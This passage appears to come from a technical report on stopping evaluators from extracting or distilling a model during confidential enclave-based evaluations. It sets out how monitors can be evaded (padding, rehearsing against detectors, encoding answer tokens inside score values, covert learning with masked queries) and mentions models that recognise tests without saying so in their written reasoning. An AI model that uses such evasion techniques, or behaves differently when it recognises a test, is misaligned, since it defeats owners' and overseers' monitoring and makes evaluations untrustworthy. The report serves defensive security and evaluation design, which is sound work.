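| Keeping the MMD score low | 70% | 67.4% |
| Staying close to ordinary traffic | 78% | 67.1% |

The copier gained little, and the student lost roughly a third of its accuracy above the 50 percent or so that guessing would give on a two-way choice. MMD still flagged every window in which extraction queries made up at least a tenth of the total. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that a stronger copier could search a larger pool of queries or rephrase them.

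More worryingly, Khilar found that a copier that knew the two-scale test could cut detection from 80 to 31 percent without any padding, by ordering its maths questions so that their unusual features cancelled out. Khilar did not train a student on these queries, but they were all still maths questions, so they were probably almost as useful for training.

The parties can make it harder for an evaluator to rehearse against the detector without keeping the detector secret. The evaluator would first send the enclave a hash of its complete test list. The enclave would then pick one of several public text encoders at random and run the detector with it. Liu, Guo and Dong tried MMD with five encoders, and the false alarm rate stayed between 0.3 and 1.7 percent, so a random choice would rarely flag an honest evaluator. A copier would have to find queries that pass with every encoder. The encoders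 should be as different as possible, since queries tuned to one may also work against a similar one.

### Test items that are also good training data

An evaluator doesn't need to disguise its queries if it chooses a valid test that is also useful for training. It could run a large pool of questions through its own model, keep the ones that model gets wrong, and submit them as a hard test of the owner's model. The scores would be genuine, and the transcripts would cover what the evaluator's model needs to learn.

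The limit on the least detectable campaign gives no protection here because it depends on useful queries being rare in normal traffic, as maths queries were in WildChat. In a maths evaluation, normal traffic consists of maths questions, so $p$ is close to 1 and the copier doesn't need to add unusual queries.

Khilar proves a more general limit that applies directly to this case. Suppose a share $\pi$ of honest streams has the same statistical pattern as the copier's. A detector cannot treat the two differently, so if it catches the copier with probability $q$, it also flags those honest streams with probability $q$. They alone produce a false alarm rate of $\pi q$, which must not exceed the permitted rate $\alpha$:

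$$q \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If a fifth of honest evaluations look just like a copier's and the parties permit a 1 percent false alarm rate, the detector can catch at most 5 percent of such copiers. Theorists who study covert learning have shown how a sender can learn something specific from queries that look innocent.

The best time to counter such evasion is before the test, when the parties negotiate its specification. Measuring a pass rate usually takes fewer items than training a student model. The margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points with 1,000 items and about 1.4 with 5,000. The owner can reasonably ask why an evaluator needs the extra precision, and why it needs full reasoning for every item. A good evaluator will sometimes have answers to both, for example when it is looking for rare failures.

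### Hiding answers in the scores

The owner could avoid these problems by releasing only scores, but the evaluator still supplies the program that scores the answers, and that program has to read them. It could report scores that secretly encode the model's text. A detector that monitors only queries would miss this, because the queries could be the same as those in an honest test. No published experiment has measured this channel, but its capacity is easy to estimate.

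Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, three token numbers $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ fit into a single score:

$$s = t_1 + 10^5\, t_2 + 10^{10}\, t_3$$

The result stays below $10^{15}$, and a 64-bit floating-point number can store every whole number up to about $9 \times 10^{15}$ exactly. Dividing the result by $10^{15}$ would make it look like a mark between 0 and 1 with many decimal places. At three tokens per mark, a 5,000-item test could leak 15,000 tokens, or 15 answers of 1,000 tokens each. With ten marks per item, it could leak 150 answers, more than the hundred that were enough to draw out the Qwen student's maths skills.

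The list of approved functions in the design by Trask and colleagues does not prevent this encoding, because it needs only multiplication and addition, and the evaluator receives the scores through the approved route. The channel made no difference in the 2026 pilot, because AVERI received the full answers.

A reviewer who could read all the marking code would probably notice such arithmetic. In the 2024 pilot, both organisations reviewed and signed all the code, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) confirms that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the biology dataset. That script was short, but marking code for a real test may include the answer key or a list of phrases that count as dangerous, which would reveal a good deal about the test to the owner. Bucknall and colleagues criticise earlier proposals on these grounds,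 since they require the owner to see and approve every piece of audit code. Review also works poorly when a language model does the marking, because the evaluator could use the model's instructions to request an encoded answer in ways that are hard to spot.

A fixed score format is more dependable. The evaluator could keep its marking code secret, but a few lines of open code would convert each result to a pass or a fail before it left the enclave. The secret code could then release no more than one bit per item, however it was written. For 5,000 items, marks from 0 to 10 would raise the limit from 5,000 to about 17,300 bits. Trask and colleagues report that in the 2024 pilot, the researcher submitted policies for inputs, outputs and running conditions along with the code. The output policy would be a natural place to set the score format. It should also cover error messages, log files and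 running times, because the marking code could hide data in any of them.

Five thousand bits are too few to train a student model, but they could carry a short secret, such as the hidden instructions a company gives its model. To check for this, the enclave could re-mark a random sample of 100 answers with a marking model that both sides accept. If honest marking would pass about half the items, results that encode a secret would disagree with that model about half the time. A more careful evaluator might falsify only 5 percent of the results, hoping that these would look like ordinary disagreements between markers. It could still hide up to about 1,430 bits. Releasing only the total score would cut the limit to 12.3 bits.

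### One known evaluator with a fixed test list

Extraction by an evaluator in a double-blind test should be easier to detect than extraction by an anonymous API customer, because the owner knows the evaluator's identity and the evaluator can commit to its full list of queries before it sees any answer.

| Evasion | Anonymous API customer | Known evaluator with a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public questions | Easy | Easy if they fit the specification |
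| Padding | Send more queries to make up for it | Harder, since padding uses up limited places |
| Splitting | Open more accounts | Much harder, since other institutes have to take part |
| Slowly changing what looks normal | Possible | Impossible if the reference traffic is frozen |
| Rehearsal | Requires guesses about the detector | Easier with an open detector |
| Follow-up questions based on earlier answers | Easy | Impossible |
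| Valid test items that are useful for training | Easy | Easy |
| Answers hidden in scores | Unnecessary, since the customer receives the text | Possible unless the score format is fixed |

The ban on follow-up questions rules out extraction methods such as QEDKS, which bases about half its queries on earlier answers. Holding back the answers until the verdict also means that an evaluator caught copying the model inside an enclave would leave without any answers. In Khilar's experiments, the monitors usually caught an unpadded campaign in its first week, but by then the student had already gained 8.8 points.

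A fixed list of queries doesn't suit automated jailbreak searches or long agent tasks, which produce the most valuable transcripts, because each prompt depends on the last answer. The evaluator can fix the starting tasks and the program that generates later queries, but not the queries themselves. An evaluator trying to copy the model could then build its follow-up questions into that program, and the owner would have to rely on someone noticing them in the code.

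## What has been proved about the limits of watching queries

The evasions described so far worked against particular detectors, so a better detector might have caught them. But for some simple kinds of model, theorists have proved that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no detector that runs in a reasonable time can catch every copier.

The proofs treat extraction as a problem in learning theory. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) drew this connection early. It compared someone copying a model to an *active learner*, a program that chooses which inputs to get answers for, unlike a *passive learner*, which receives random inputs. The paper also warned that owners might have to make their models less accurate to prevent copying.

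Some models are much easier to learn for someone who can choose the inputs. Suppose a model takes 1,024 bits as input and answers 0 or 1, but uses only 20 of those bits. It takes a majority vote of ten of them and flips the result if the sum of the other ten is odd. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, give functions of this kind as an example that no known method seems able to learn from random inputs. A learner who chooses the inputs can find the ten bits in the sum with about a thousand queries, by flipping one input bit at a time and noting which flips always change the answer.

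Those queries differ from one another by a single bit, and detectors such as PRADA and SEAT look for that pattern. The copier therefore needs to get the same information from queries that look random.

### Masking a query

Canetti and Karchmer call their solution *covert learning*. They imagine a biologist who wants to be the only person to learn anything from her experiments, even though she runs them in a public laboratory where anyone can watch.

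Their definition has two requirements. First, the learner must end up with a function that is nearly as accurate as the best one in the class it is searching. Second, there must be a *simulator*, a program that receives only random inputs with the model's answers and produces a fake record of the learner's queries and answers. The fake record must be indistinguishable from the real one to any *efficient* program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Someone who watches the learner therefore gains no more than they would from random examples.

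The simplest case is a *parity function*. The model holds a secret list $k$ of $n$ bits. It adds up the input bits at the positions where $k$ has a 1, and answers 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Write $\oplus$ for adding two lists bit by bit, with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Parity functions have a convenient property:

$$f(a \oplus b) = f(a) \oplus f(b)$$

Suppose $n = 4$ and $k = 0110$, and the copier wants to know the second bit of $k$. The obvious query is $q = 0100$, because the model's answer is then the bit itself. To hide this query, the copier also sends four random ones:

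| Query | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1101 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0011 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0110 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 1001 | 0 |
| Masked query | 1110 | 0 |

The copier secretly picks some of the random queries, here $x_1$ and $x_3$, and adds them to get 1011. It then adds a little random noise, 0001, to get the mask, 1010. Finally, it adds the mask to $q$ and sends the result, 1110, instead of $q$.

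The copier decodes the model's answer, 0, by adding to it the answers it already has for $x_1$ and $x_3$. This gives $0 \oplus 1 \oplus 0 = 1$, which is the correct second bit of $k$.

In general, the random queries form the columns of a matrix $X$, a secret list $s$ records which of them the copier picked, and $e$ is the noise:

$$\hat{q} = Xs \oplus e \oplus q$$

Decoding gives $f(q) \oplus f(e)$, so the result is right whenever $f(e) = 0$. In the example, noise of 0010 would have produced the wrong bit. To limit these errors, Canetti and Karchmer make both $e$ and $s$ sparse, setting each bit to 1 with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. They assume that $k$ is equally sparse, so $e$ and $k$ overlap in one position on average.

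The model in their version also makes random mistakes, with the same probability. Without these mistakes, a copier could find $k$ from about $n$ random examples by ordinary algebra and would need no mask. They prove that, even with both sources of error, each decoded bit is right at least 50.1 percent of the time. The copier repeats each query under fresh masks and takes the majority.

### The assumption that hides the mask

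An observer who knows $X$ and sees the masked query could solve for $s$ if there were no noise. The noise turns this into a famous problem called *learning parity with noise*, or LPN. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell noisy sums from random bits. For every program $D$ that runs in time $T$,

$$\Big|\Pr[D(A, As \oplus e) = 1] - \Pr[D(A, r) = 1]\Big| \leq \frac{1}{T}$$

where $A$ is a random matrix of bits, $s$ is the secret, $e$ is the noise and $r$ is a list of random bits. In the masking scheme, the random queries supply $A$ and the mask is $As \oplus e$. If the mask looks random, so does anything the copier adds to it.

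Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to *decision trees*, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The model may be any tree of *polynomial size*, meaning that its size grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The copier runs Goldreich–Levin, a standard algorithm that finds the parity functions most closely correlated with a model's answers, but masks its queries. The copier can then no longer decode single answers correctly, but it can recover these parity functions from many answers and combine them into a copy. The copy's error rate is at most about four times that of the best decision tree.

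This version finds only parity functions that involve few bits. The noise flips one bit in eight, so the signal from a parity function of $d$ bits shrinks to $0.75^d$ of its original strength. That leaves 5.6 percent for ten bits and practically nothing for 100. The decision-tree result also needs a stronger assumption, that solving LPN takes longer than $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for every constant $c$ once $n$ is large enough.

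Altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, as some owners do, doesn't reliably defeat the method either. Canetti and Karchmer give the learner a supply of random inputs whose correct answers it already knows. In each round, the learner decides at random whether to send masked queries or to send some of the known inputs and check the replies. An efficient observer can't tell the two kinds of round apart, so it can't alter the answers to masked queries without risking being caught in a checking round.

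### Complete and sound defences

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, used covert learning to derive a general result about detectors. An *observational defence* is any method that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, which requires a low false alarm rate. It is *sound* if it catches copiers and prevents them from rebuilding the model, which requires a high detection rate.

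Karchmer shows that a defence with both properties can be provably secure if the model is hard enough to learn from random examples. Theorists call such learning *PAC (probably approximately correct) learning*. If honest clients send random inputs and a defence could force everyone else to do the same, honest clients would notice no restriction, and copiers would learn too little from the examples they received. Much practical work on detectors relies on roughly this idea, since it tries to force copiers to behave like ordinary customers.

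An efficient detector can check only whether queries *look* random. Karchmer's main theorem covers models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If LPN is as hard as the decision-tree result assumes, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound and also meet even a basic form of completeness.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose a detector flagged masked queries noticeably more often than random ones. It would then be an efficient program for telling the two apart, which the assumption rules out. So

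$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{masked queries}) \approx P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{random queries})$$

with a difference too small to matter. If a detector flags 1 percent of honest clients who send random inputs, it flags about 1 percent of these copiers, no more than if it raised alarms by lottery. Khilar's limit on detection, $q \leq \alpha/\pi$, gives the same answer when every honest stream shares the copier's statistical pattern and $\pi$ equals 1. Khilar's result requires the patterns to be truly the same, whereas here it is enough that no efficient program can find the difference.

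Language models may fail Karchmer's condition for security in a simpler way. Student models have learned from ordinary chatbot prompts, so a copier can learn something from honest-looking queries, and one who is satisfied with that doesn't need to disguise anything. Canetti and Karchmer call covert learning trivial when random examples are enough.

### Whether the algorithms of 2026 break the assumption

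In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption theorists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ on-off switches to satisfy a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. LPN is a different problem, but many cryptographers would have called both the hypothesis and the hardness of LPN safe assumptions, which is a reason to check whether the new algorithms help an observer detect a copier.

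The new algorithms don't appear to break the assumption behind the decision-tree theorem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Breaking the assumption would take an LPN algorithm with an exponent of about $\sqrt{n}$. The table compares the exponents for $n = 10{,}000$, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors, so it shows only how far apart the growth rates are.

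| Algorithm | Exponent | At $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| One that would break the assumption | $\sqrt{n}$ | 100 |
| Blum–Kalai–Wasserman, for LPN | $n/\log n$ | about 1,100 |
| The 2026 algorithms, for 3-SAT | $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ | about 7,300 |

The algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman first published in 2000 looks for a small set of equations that add up to a single bit of the secret, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). Each equation added to the sum makes an error more likely. If one equation in eight is wrong, a sum of ten gives the right bit only about 53 percent of the time, so the algorithm needs a very large number of equations.

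The 2026 algorithms would perform worse on LPN than the last row of the table shows, because LPN would first have to be translated into 3-SAT. Each LPN equation involves about half of the secret's $n$ bits, while a 3-SAT rule can mention only three variables. The natural translation keeps a running total for each equation, which adds about $n/2$ variables per equation. With $n$ equations, a 10,000-bit secret gives about 50 million variables, and trying every possible secret would be faster than running the new algorithms on a problem that size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out the same obstacle in graph problems, where an encoding with around $n \log n$ variables already loses the benefit of the new algorithms.

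Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026). For problems with a limited number of rules per variable, the proof guarantees no speed-up over brute force on any input small enough to write down.

Anthropic's cryptography results from the end of November 2026 don't settle the matter either. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers on lattice-based encryption, one of which gives new methods of attack for a quantum computer. LPN is related to the lattice problems, but an attack on one doesn't automatically work on the other.

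The assumption therefore still stands, but the refutation of a 27-year-old hypothesis is a reason to be less confident in it. Its failure wouldn't help owners, because a copier could use a fast algorithm for LPN to learn noisy parity functions directly from random queries, so it would have nothing to hide.

### Applying the theorem to an enclave

No published work appears to apply Karchmer's theorem to confidential evaluations, so the conclusions here are inferences from the theorem's definitions. Suppose the model is a small decision tree and the agreed test may consist of random inputs.

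The theorem covers every efficient program, including MMD, a language-model judge and a panel of five judges, so moving the detector into an enclave would not help. Keeping the rules secret or picking an encoder at random would not help either, because the copier doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

Committing to the test list beforehand does not stop this attack either. The copier can write every masked query before it sees any answers, since the masks depend only on its own random choices. Karchmer calls the attack *nonadaptive* for this reason. A fixed list does stop a copier who needs earlier answers to choose later queries.

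A detector inside the enclave could also read the model's weights. In Canetti and Karchmer's general definition, the observer chooses the function and still cannot tell the real record from the simulated one. Reading the activations would not help either, because an efficient program can compute them from the weights and the queries. The parity result is formally weaker, since it assumes that the function is drawn at random rather than chosen by the observer. But the masks don't depend on the function, so knowing $k$ would not make the queries look any less random.

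Withholding the individual answers does stop the attack. The copier decodes each masked query by combining its answer with the answers to other queries, and a total score over thousands of items doesn't reveal those answers. Reporting pass or fail for each item doesn't prevent the attack here, though such results are poor training material for a language model. If the model answers only yes or no, an evaluator with the answer key can work out each answer from the pass or fail. A decision tree with 100 questions about a 1,024-bit input can be written in about 1,300 bits, so 5,000 results can carry enough information to describe the entire model.

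The theorem also assumes that the defence only watches queries. If an evaluator says that its inputs are random, an enclave could instead offer to draw them itself. A copier can't mask a query that it doesn't choose, and an honest evaluator who wanted random inputs would lose nothing by accepting. This doesn't help with tests that experts write by hand, but those tests don't look like random bits.

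### How far the result reaches

The published attacks need far too many queries for a real evaluation. At $n = 100$, the parity scheme is insecure because about one mask in 38,000 would contain no noise, and an observer could solve for its secret by ordinary algebra. At $n = 10{,}000$, such a mask practically never occurs, but each decoded bit is right only about 50.9 percent of the time. Getting each bit right with 99 percent confidence takes roughly 17,000 rounds, and a round that covers every bit of $k$ has 20,000 queries. The total exceeds 300 million queries, about twice as many as in the largest copying campaign Anthropic has reported.

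The decision-tree attack needs even more queries. One factor in Canetti and Karchmer's query count grows as roughly $n^{4.8}$, and for inputs of 1,000 bits it comes to about 3 trillion. They wanted to prove that the count grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$ and had no reason to keep it small, so an attack that needs fewer queries may exist. Few people seem to be looking for one. In *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), Anand, Caro, Karchmer and colleagues note that covert learning has produced few new algorithms since 2021, and suggest that the strict definition and the need for hardness assumptions may be the reasons. Their own methods avoid those assumptions, but mostly for learning from quantum data.

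The kind of input matters as much as the number. Canetti and Karchmer's proofs require uniformly random bits, which a detector built for English text would immediately flag. Karchmer extended the attack to some *product distributions*, in which each bit may be more likely to be 0 or 1 but is still independent of the others. The extension works only for functions that depend on very few input bits, about the logarithm of $n$. Ordinary text is far from a product distribution because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. The inputs to a model that makes yes-or-no decisions from a long form of tick-boxes come closer, though the boxes are seldom independent either.

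No one has demonstrated covert learning against a language model, and it isn't obvious how it would work. The masks work for parity functions because the answer to a sum of queries is the sum of the answers. No similar property is known for prompts, so an evaluator can't add a question about viruses to two random questions and later subtract the answers to the random ones.

If a copier instead hid an encoded question in an innocent-looking prompt, a detector running the same model on that prompt could probably decode it too, because the model would have only the prompt to work from. In covert learning, the copier never shares the secret needed to interpret the answers. A version for language would need the same property, which means finding harmless questions whose answers, once combined, reveal the answer to a different question.

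## Protections that do not depend on detection

An owner can limit what a copier gains without identifying the copier. The enclave can restrict what an evaluator sends in or takes out, and these restrictions work even if the queries look innocent. They follow principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside access, such as giving evaluators no more access or data than the task needs. But they also apply to honest evaluators, so each one rules out some useful tests.

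| Measure | What goes in | What the enclave enforces | Extraction it blocks | Honest tests it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on queries and tokens | An agreed maximum | Stops the test at the maximum | Attacks that need millions of queries | Searches for very rare failures; long agent tasks |
| Fixed test list | A hash of all the questions, sent before the first answer | Refuses any question not on the list | Methods that build on earlier answers | Open-ended red-teaming |
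| Grading inside the enclave | The questions and a grading program | Deletes the answers after grading | Training a student on the answers | Human grading |
| Fixed format and size for results | An agreed form, such as pass or fail | Blocks anything that doesn't fit | Answers hidden in the scores | Reading transcripts; taking activations away to study |
| Cumulative budget | Signed totals from earlier tests | Refuses a test that would exceed the budget | Campaigns split over many tests | Frequent retesting |

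*Red-teaming* means trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model, usually by following up whatever seems promising.

### Limits on what goes in

A cap has to cover tokens as well as queries, because an evaluator with 1,000 queries could otherwise put 20 questions in each. Even then, it does little against distillation, since researchers have trained student models on 1,000 answers. A fixed list of queries can also allow extraction, because most of the extraction methods that Liu and colleagues compared draw their queries from a pool prepared in advance.

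Fixed lists also make it harder for an honest evaluator to find bugs in its code, because it can't test the code on the real model. The design by Trask and colleagues partly solves this by letting the owner supply a mock model with the same interface. The evaluator downloads the mock and debugs its code on it without using any queries. However, a mock won't show how the real model words its answers, which can badly distort a score.

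### Limits on what comes out

Schnabl and colleagues built a system that grades a model's answers inside an enclave. It loads a fixed test and grading program, runs them on the model, and outputs a single aggregated result. It also publishes a signed statement tying that result to the exact model and test. They tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. If the result is a number of passes out of 500, it can carry at most about 9 bits of information.

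Their results also show that a single score can hide why a model did poorly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 51.4 percent, or 57.4 percent excluding answers that the program couldn't parse. The program therefore failed to parse about one answer in ten. An evaluator that received only the lower figure couldn't tell whether the model lacked knowledge or had used the wrong format. Releasing the number of unparsed answers as well would fix this and reveal at most 9 more bits.

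Other grading mistakes are harder to count. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) says that automatic grading, often by a language model, is increasingly central to evaluation but has particular limitations. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves. Under a scores-only rule, they would have had to trust a program to do the grading. They could have tested the program beforehand on answers from an openly available model, but the owner's model might fail in ways that the open one doesn't.

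As a compromise, the enclave could release a small random sample of the transcripts. If it released 200 answers out of 5,000, a human reader would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 2 percent of answers. For a failure that affects one answer in 1,000, the chance would be about 18 percent. The enclave itself has to choose the sample, because an evaluator's grading program could pick the answers most useful for training. Two hundred answers might still be enough to draw out a skill that a student model already has, but they would probably teach it little new.

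### A budget across evaluations

A budget that counts only queries treats a pass-or-fail result and a long transcript as equally risky. Separate allowances for scores, transcripts and data about the model's internals would be better. For example, if an owner allows evaluators to take away one million tokens of transcripts in total, a test that releases 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each uses a fifth of that allowance.

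The enclave Schnabl and colleagues designed can't keep this count itself, because every user session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage. Both sides would have to hold signed totals, as they would for a count of queries.

Deciding who gets the budget is harder. If all evaluators share it, the first few could use it up, but if each has its own, evaluators who cooperate can pool their transcripts. An owner that wanted less scrutiny could also set the budget low and cite the risk of copying. Resetting the budget with every small update would let a copier collect another million tokens from nearly the same model, but if it never resets, nobody can properly test new versions.

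### Studying a model's internals

Many evaluators now want more access than a scores-only rule allows. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether models covertly pursue their own aims, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models can recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test would still get a good score.

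*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but also a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to narrow that gap. It combines an enclave with a standard interface that gives the evaluator analytical signals from inside the model without revealing the raw parameters. Results leave through a "governed egress pipeline", a controlled exit meant to limit the risk of extraction. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently, to encourage more owners to take part.

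The exit matters because activations take up a lot of space. For a model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, recording one list of activations per layer produces 655,360 numbers per token, or about 1.3 megabytes at 16 bits each. After about 107,000 tokens, or 107 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the recordings would be as large as the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. An evaluator might not be able to work out the weights from them, but the size of the release would no longer rule it out.

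By contrast, a program that searched for backdoors inside the enclave and released one 16-bit number per item would output only 10 kilobytes for a 5,000-item test. The exit should therefore release finished analyses rather than raw recordings where possible. The evaluator's analysis program could still hide data in its results, as a grading program can, so those results need a fixed format too.

Only part of such a system exists. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface for studying internals as a design that still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has made some progress with an architecture of this kind. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected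 GPUs while a tool copied out activations, and also demonstrated the layer that controls access. They don't report any attempt to extract a model through the exit. Trying this would be the most useful next experiment.

### How many queries an attacker needs

An owner would like to know how small a release has to be to make extraction impossible. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, relate the number of queries an attacker needs to the information in each answer. Let $T$ be what the attacker wants to know and $Z$ what it sees in one answer. The *mutual information* $I(Z;T)$ is the number of bits that one answer reveals about $T$, on average. Their main formula gives the minimum number of queries for learning $T$ with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$:

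$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

If each answer reveals 0.01 bits and the attacker accepts a 1 percent error rate, the attacker needs at least about 664 queries. Doubling the number of bits each answer reveals halves that minimum.

They tested the formula on seven language models with three kinds of attack, designed to reveal a model's hidden instructions, bypass its safeguards, or recover text it had been trained to forget. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries if they saw only the answers, about 100 if they also saw token scores, and a few dozen if they saw the model's full reasoning. For attacks that adapted each query to earlier answers, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the leak.

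Attacks that only paraphrased prepared prompts needed far more queries than adaptive attacks, and the extra information hardly helped them. This gives some support to fixed test lists, but the adaptive attacks also used more sophisticated search methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the list.

None of these attacks was model extraction, and the main formula doesn't hold in every case. Suppose $T$ is the result of a fair coin toss and the model outputs it accurately. One answer reveals one bit, which is enough to determine $T$, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for a 1 percent error rate. The inverse relationship is more reliable when each answer provides only weak, noisy information about $T$.

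Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for a target with $K$ possible values, which doesn't have this flaw and suits extraction better. If all the values are equally likely, then

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has about 1.12 trillion bits of weights. If every combination of weights were equally likely, an attacker would need about 560 billion bits to have a 50% chance of recovering them all.

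| Released for each query | Most bits it can carry | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 560 billion |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | About 16,600 | 34 million |
| The same answer with full token scores | About 1.6 billion | 350 |

Real weights are not random, so the true minimums are lower. The table still shows that exact recovery from scores is infeasible, and that revealing full token scores removes nearly all of this protection.

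The result is much less useful against distillation, because a copier who trains a student model doesn't need the original weights. The copier needs only what the student still lacks, and there is no agreed way to measure that in bits. In Khilar's experiments, 100 answers were enough to improve a student that already had some skill at maths.

An owner who uses measured leakage to set a query cap is likely to set it too high. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate $I(Z;T)$ with methods designed to give a lower bound, and underestimating the leak makes extraction look harder than it is. The size of the release is a cruder guide, but it errs on the safe side.

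### Making suspicious queries more expensive

An older idea was to slow copiers down instead of blocking them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that makes customers solve a puzzle before they can read the model's answers. The server sends a string, and the customer looks for an ending that gives the whole string a hash starting with $k$ zeros. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, but the server can check the solution with a single hash.

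The puzzles get harder as a customer's queries appear to reveal more about the model. To estimate how much each query reveals, the owner trains a group of models, called teachers, on its own data and has them vote on the answer. The more the teachers disagree, the higher the estimate. The server adds up the estimates for a customer's queries and compares the total with what would be normal for an honest customer. The waiting time grows exponentially with the difference.

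On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an honest customer's 9,000 queries took 182 seconds instead of 148. A copier who sent 9,000 borrowed photographs had to wait more than six and a half hours. But a copier whose pictures resembled the training data needed only 8,000 queries, which took 163 seconds instead of 132. The resulting copy was 91.7 percent accurate, compared with 95.6 percent for the original.

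The method therefore still depends on detection, and it fails against the same copiers that the early detectors miss. It would be a poor fit for a double-blind evaluation of a language model. The experiments used 50 to 250 teachers, and no owner would train that many frontier models. A government laboratory could easily supply the computation needed to solve the puzzles, and an owner that saw the resulting delays would learn something about the test.

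### When an alarm is still worth having

If only a total score leaves the enclave, a detector can prevent almost no extraction, because a copier gets the same few bits whether or not an alarm goes off. A copier that knew this would have no reason to send extraction queries, so nearly every alarm would be false, and each would reveal something about an honest test. An owner that releases only scores should therefore leave the detector out.

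Transcripts are worth stealing, so an alarm can still change what the owner does. The detector in the earlier example produced 2.2 false alarms for every real one. If a fifth of honest evaluations looked just like copiers' evaluations, it could catch at most 5 percent of copiers. At that limit, it would produce about 40 false alarms for every real one.

Whether such an alarm is worth acting on depends on the owner's response. Suppose a successful copy would cost 100 units, cancelling an honest test costs 10, and withholding only its transcripts while releasing its scores costs 2. With 40 false alarms for each copy prevented, cancelling every flagged test would cost 400 units in false alarms for every 100 saved. Withholding only the transcripts would cost 80, so the alarm would be worth acting on.

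A tighter limit can reverse that decision. If the enclave released only a random sample of 200 transcripts, the loss from a successful copy might fall from 100 units to 20. Even if an honest evaluator still lost 2 units when the sample was withheld, acting on the alarm would cause 80 units of loss to prevent 20, so the owner would do better to release the sample every time.

An alarm can matter most in open-ended red-teaming and long agent tasks, where the evaluator needs many transcripts and can't fix its queries in advance. With the ten fixed checkpoints suggested earlier, a 5,000-item test would release its transcripts in batches of 500. If the detector fired before the second batch was released, a copier would get 500 answers instead of 5,000.
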